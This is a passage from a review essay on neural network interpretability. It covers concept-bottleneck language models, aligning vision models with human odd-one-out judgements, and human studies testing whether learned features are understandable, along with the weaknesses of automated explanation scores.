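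Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that an earlier version without a residual performed almost as well as ordinary models. In a later test on smaller models, however, removing the residual cut accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%, and Guide Labs kept the residual. Even the version without a residual could send information through its unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the known ones.

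The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a broader concern that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable although the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is too strong for the last step, where each active concept changes the scores of words. But the decomposition doesn't explain how the 32 transformer layers before that step work. Those layers might determine the model's advice about the stock, with "Risk and Danger" only recording the result. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the entire model understandable.

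Guide Labs' attempts to steer the model also show that a labelled vector may not work as a control. Researchers added a concept's vector to the activity of earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the vector was added, a failure that Guide Labs associates with less common concepts. Further training on such interventions improved steering, and the steered text then averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality, on scales from 0 to 2. Before that further training, describing the concept in a prompt had produced averages of 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

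### Whether interpretability improved with scale

Guide Labs concludes that its models become easier to understand as they grow. It trained smaller models with different amounts of computation and tracked four measures:

- how well the model detected the labelled concepts
- how little the known and discovered concepts overlapped
- the concepts' share of each prediction
- how well the words that a concept promoted matched its name, as rated by a language model

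All four improved with more computation, both in models that fill in masked tokens and in models that predict the next token. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5 on the match between words and names, close to the 3.87 predicted from the smaller models.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because training directly rewards the first two measures and encourages the third. Larger models therefore partly just became better at what they were trained to do. The match between words and names was the only measure that training did not target directly. The smaller models with concept layers covered a 31-fold range of computation. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them, so the claim about large scale depends on one model. In the 2025 report, Ismail and colleagues found, using a different measure, that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes. More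 training did not always help either. The overlap between known and discovered concepts rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main run, and later changes to the training only partly reversed the rise.

The concept layer's effect on performance is easier to measure. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. According to Guide Labs, those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so not all of the gap is due to the concept layer. A comparison of otherwise similar models with and without the layer showed a small effect that did not grow with scale.

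### Learning from the odd one out

People can also supply a prior without naming any concepts. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) uses judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

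The human data came from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people. It covers only 1,854 images, and large models trained directly on so few would quickly overfit and lose other skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took an existing vision model and trained a linear map on top of its representation, leaving the model itself unchanged. The map makes the model's choices match people's, including how divided people are. This gave them a teacher.
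2. They used the teacher to group the 1.28 million images of ImageNet into broad clusters. They then drew two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible choice.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty on the squared change in each weight kept the students close to their original state.

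The probabilities come from the similarity of each pair, measured by multiplying the two representations coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. If the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability that the starfish is the odd one out is

e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79

The student models learn from another model's predictions of what people would choose, not from the human choices themselves. These predictions extend judgements about 1,854 images to more than a million others.

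Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result on new judgements from 473 people. On images from very different categories, the student models agreed with the majority on 36% to 57% of choices before this training, where guessing would give 33%, and on 66% to 69% afterwards. This was higher than the 62% agreement between a single person and the majority of the others. Agreement improved less on finer distinctions within a category. On choices between broad categories, the models also became more uncertain where people took longer to answer.

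The students also improved at recognising new classes from one example each, with accuracy rising in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They performed better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. A prior taken from people can therefore make a vision model more useful, at least when the penalty on changing its weights preserves what it has already learned.

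Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that their work could lead to more interpretable systems, but their experiments measured agreement, accuracy and robustness. The experiments did not test whether people could interpret individual units or trace how a student model reached its answer. The training objective gives little reason to expect that they could, because it depends only on pairwise similarities, which stay the same when a code aligned with individual units is rotated. The penalties keep the models near their original weights, but this training did not make those weights interpretable.

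The organisation of the representation did become more familiar. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds, and training moved them towards other animals. This could help someone examine which images a model groups together, but not which features produce the grouping. The researchers also note that human judgements may differ between cultures and contain mistakes, which a student model can learn.

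### Descriptions, programs and people's own performance

Language can convey more about how people divide up a task than a choice between pictures can. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines* (2022), Sreejan Kumar and colleagues trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a grid. During training, some agents also had to predict a representation of either a person's description of the pattern or a short program that generates it.

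Both kinds of extra training made the agents behave more like people. Template-generated descriptions and programs without reusable parts helped less. The researchers attribute the difference to abstraction. A person can describe a whole pattern with one word, such as "staircase", and a program can store a repeated operation and reuse it. Representing the pattern as a unit would help an agent predict such a compact description. The evidence concerns behaviour, though, and two agents can behave alike while computing their answers differently, as the two skull networks did.

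In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues chose between models by combining how well each fits the data with a prior that favours models people can use easily. The prior was higher when people took less time to work out a model's prediction from an explanation, so it depended on human responses rather than a formula such as the one behind a sparsity penalty. A slightly less accurate model could therefore be chosen if people found it much easier to follow.

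Every evaluation needs a user study, so the researchers could not evaluate the model at each training step. They first found a varied set of models that all predicted well. They then tested a few on people and used the results to estimate which untested model was most worth trying next, assuming that similar models are about equally easy to use.

The preferred models suggested that different structural measures, such as the size of a decision tree or the number of features it uses, matter on different datasets. If that holds generally, no fixed penalty can fully replace measurements of people. But the method could only choose among models that ordinary training had already produced, so it cannot create a readable model if none of the candidates is readable. The explanations were also small decision trees, and a large network would need a readable explanation before anyone could take the test.

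## Whether people understand the resulting features better

Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the features of their retrained models, and most research on the other priors has not tested this either. Researchers usually report circuit sizes, disentanglement scores or ratings by language models instead, because these take far less time and money than experiments with people. In the experiments that do involve people, participants typically study examples of what a feature responds to and then predict something about it.

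### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation explains a unit with synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts until they activate the unit strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared these images with ordinary photographs that activate the same unit. Participants saw examples that activated a unit of InceptionV1 strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would give 50%. In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs.

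The synthetic images helped people less than plain photographs did, even though the method that generated them favored natural-looking results. In a second experiment with 23 people, specialists did no better than lay participants. Units that other researchers had described as especially clear were not significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones.

People do much worse when they must identify which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy still strongly activated a given unit. Workers were right 60% of the time without examples of what the unit responds to. Examples raised accuracy only slightly, to about 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67%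 with the alternatives, which included photographs.

### Larger, newer and more robust models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine image models using the task with two new photographs. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of these answers passed the quality checks.

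When shown photographs as examples, people were about 80% accurate for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. No model's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and accuracy was lower for the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Models that classified images more accurately, or whose decisions were more like people's, did not have more predictable units. These results are the main evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve.

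One of the nine models was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes, so the study also tested robustness as a prior. With synthetic images as examples, people predicted this network's units substantially better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other model except GoogLeNet. With photographs, which helped people more than synthetic images did for every model, the robust network had no clear advantage. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that images made to activate a robust network's units show recognisable content. Robust training seems to improve the synthetic images without helping people who already have good examples, although a single robust network is limited evidence.

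The scores of about 80% also come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme photographs for two models. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activity, and with synthetic examples people did little better than chance. Someone can therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most without understanding how it behaves on most others.

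The researchers also looked for properties that make a unit predictable. Units with sparser activity were no easier for people to predict, which counts against the simplest argument for sparse activity. But the models were trained without a sparsity prior, so the result does not show what such a prior would do.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Participants can sometimes choose the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other is probably correct. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants who couldn't rule out the wrong photograph should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0%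 for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer scored about 27 points above its new baseline, and the ResNet-50 about 23. It is fairly safe to conclude that scale brought no large gain, but small differences between models are unreliable. Colin and colleagues did not run this control on the robust network, so its baseline is unknown.

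They then designed two tasks in which elimination doesn't help. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, which avoids judging a model by its polysemantic units. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a click on a point of average activity scores 50 and a click on the most active point scores 100. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

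| Model | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses, and all of them scored below the supervised model of the same size. The comparison may favour the supervised models because they learned to predict categories that people had named, and because the researchers selected features that mattered for classifying ImageNet pictures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood the features.

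Two properties of the models correlated with better scores, and both resemble proposed priors. One was locality, the tendency of a feature to be active in only a small part of the image (rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score). The scoring method alone does not explain this correlation, because random clicks would on average score lower for concentrated features. The other was agreement with people about which broad categories are similar (0.84), which Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models to have. Agreement on finer distinctions showed no such correlation.

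These correlations rest on only six models, which differ in many other ways. The 2023 study also found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people predicted it. DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, scored higher than DINOv2, but only an experiment that changed locality alone could show that locality was the cause.

### Matching an image with sliders

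*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use disentangled coordinates. Participants saw two images produced by the same model and a slider for each coordinate of the first image. They had to move the sliders until the first image closely matched the second. Someone who knows what each slider controls, such as size or position, can do this quickly instead of searching by trial and error.

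The researchers mainly compared an ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior favouring separate factors, with a model built from the true factors. They expected a variational autoencoder to fall in between. For handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors, they added a β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between coordinates, and a version trained with digit labels. Fifteen crowd workers took part in each condition. The table gives the share of images they matched in models with five coordinates.

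| Model | Simple shapes | Curves | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

This test gives the clearest support for a structural prior of all the tests with people. The ranking also matched two standard disentanglement scores on the shapes and curves. For the digits, the researchers kept only participants who had matched at least one image. This removed more people from the hardest condition, so it probably understated the differences.

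However, the model that used labels showed the largest gain on digits, and participants often mentioned how useful it was to choose the digit directly. The difference in completion rate between this model and the ordinary autoencoder did not meet the researchers' very strict significance threshold, which corrected for 435 statistical tests, but the difference in a measure of accumulated error did.

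In an interview, one participant said that two sliders of the variational autoencoder for shapes were "moving the object in the diagonal way". Burgess and colleagues' argument implies this kind of ambiguity when factors matter equally. The participant could still use the sliders but found them confusing.

A simpler test gave misleading results. Participants saw an image and examples of what one coordinate does, then guessed whether that coordinate was low, medium or high. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They had matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. The true factors also included the phase of a wave, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical. Even in a test with human participants, high scores can therefore reflect something other than understanding.

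The study used models with five or ten coordinates. Ross and colleagues suspect that people could not understand a model with a hundred coordinates unless only a few mattered at a time, which would require sparsity as well as disentanglement.

### Spotting the word that does not belong

Topic models, an older kind of text model, describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) is an early comparison of how accurately these models predict text and how well people understand their topics. In one task, people looked for an intruder among the five most probable words of a topic. The intruder was a word improbable in that topic but common in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" is easy to spot because the other words are all animals. In another task, people saw the start of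 a document and four topics, and picked the one topic that the model had not assigned to the document.

The researchers fitted three types of model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with eight crowd workers answering each question. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, usually predicted new text best but did worst on the tests with people. Latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats topics as nearly independent, usually did best at word intrusion. In one of its weaker topics, the probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers wrongly picked "taxis" as the intruder.

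The result shows that a model can predict better without producing more readable topics, but the differences in prediction were small. Where the correlated model beat latent Dirichlet allocation, its perplexity was at most about 4% lower. The test may also have been harder for the correlated model because, as Chang and colleagues note, an intruder might come from a closely related topic and be difficult to spot even if both topics made sense.

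### Labels that fail on new inputs

Tests with people are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers needed 25 minutes on average to name two autoencoder features and predict their activity. Generating descriptions automatically is faster, but these descriptions can fit the examples they were based on and fail on others.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticise the common practice of asking people whether a description fits the images that most strongly activate a unit. If a unit responds only to golden retrievers, the label "dog" fits all these images, even though the unit ignores most dogs. They instead measure the correlation between a unit's activity and the presence of the concept across a whole collection of images.

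This is difficult because crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 10 images in 1,000 contain the concept, workers would report it in about 129 images that lack it and only 9 that contain it. The researchers combined several ratings of each image with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear, and showed people mainly the most informative images. By their estimate, this cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions were weighted combinations of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", rather than the sentences that language models wrote.

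Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the same weakness in text. They had a language model read passages that activated a feature and write ten similar ones, then checked whether the feature was active on those too. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

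The new passages might not have matched the feature, so people compared them with the feature's real examples without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Only about 6% of the well-scored features were this unreliable, but the study had already excluded rare features and those that need a long context. Average reliability also fell as dictionaries grew, which is what feature absorption would cause.

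### High scores without reading the description

Automated scoring can also go wrong when its questions give away the answers. In a method called fuzzing, a language model reads a feature's description and some passages with marked words, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marks reveals the answer. In stored tests of GPT-2 Small, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

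The language models did not seem to rely on this pattern. Removing it did not change the average score of the one model tested. When Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, another model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 using the correct descriptions and at 0.013 using descriptions of other features. The descriptions therefore carry information. Chen concludes that one can learn little about a description from the level of its score, but does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

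Direct comparisons with people are small. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the language model's work on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. The correlation is more informative, since a high match rate can partly reflect that the people and the model usually give the same common answer. It suggests that a language model can replace a person on this task, but not that the task measures what a researcher needs to know about a feature.

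### Training on the score

Circuit size also measures understanding only indirectly. The sparse Python model had small circuits, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still could not reliably describe most of its non-zero weights.

If a proxy becomes part of the training objective, the network may improve its score on the proxy without its features becoming easier for people to understand. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automatic score that estimates how well people would choose between two photographs. It correlates well with the results of the 2023 study, but it may also share that task's uneven baselines.

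The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes work on adding the score to training as a penalty, but gives no results. It also reports that researchers there built accurate models whose feature visualisations were almost arbitrary and had no meaningful connection to how the models processed images. That experiment did not optimise the new score, but it shows that training can change what people see when they inspect a model without making its computation clearer.

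Softmax linear units come closest to a real example of higher interpretability ratings without better understanding. Elhage and colleagues' ratings rose, but weakly active features may have stayed hidden. If a network is trained to improve an interpretability score, a fair test of that score would need new participants and a task the score was not designed to predict.

### Priors that nobody has tested on people

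Several priors, including sparse weights, penalties on long connections, topographic layouts and continuity over time, do not appear to have been tested with people outside the research team. The evidence for them comes from interventions on the network, automated scores or the researchers' own inspection. The same applies to training on odd-one-out choices, although it starts from human judgements.

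Guide Labs' study with people covered only the names of its concepts. People may not find a network's explanations useful even when every learned weight is part of a readable pattern. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes a network designed this way to detect students who game a teaching system, but leaves testing its explanations with people to future work.
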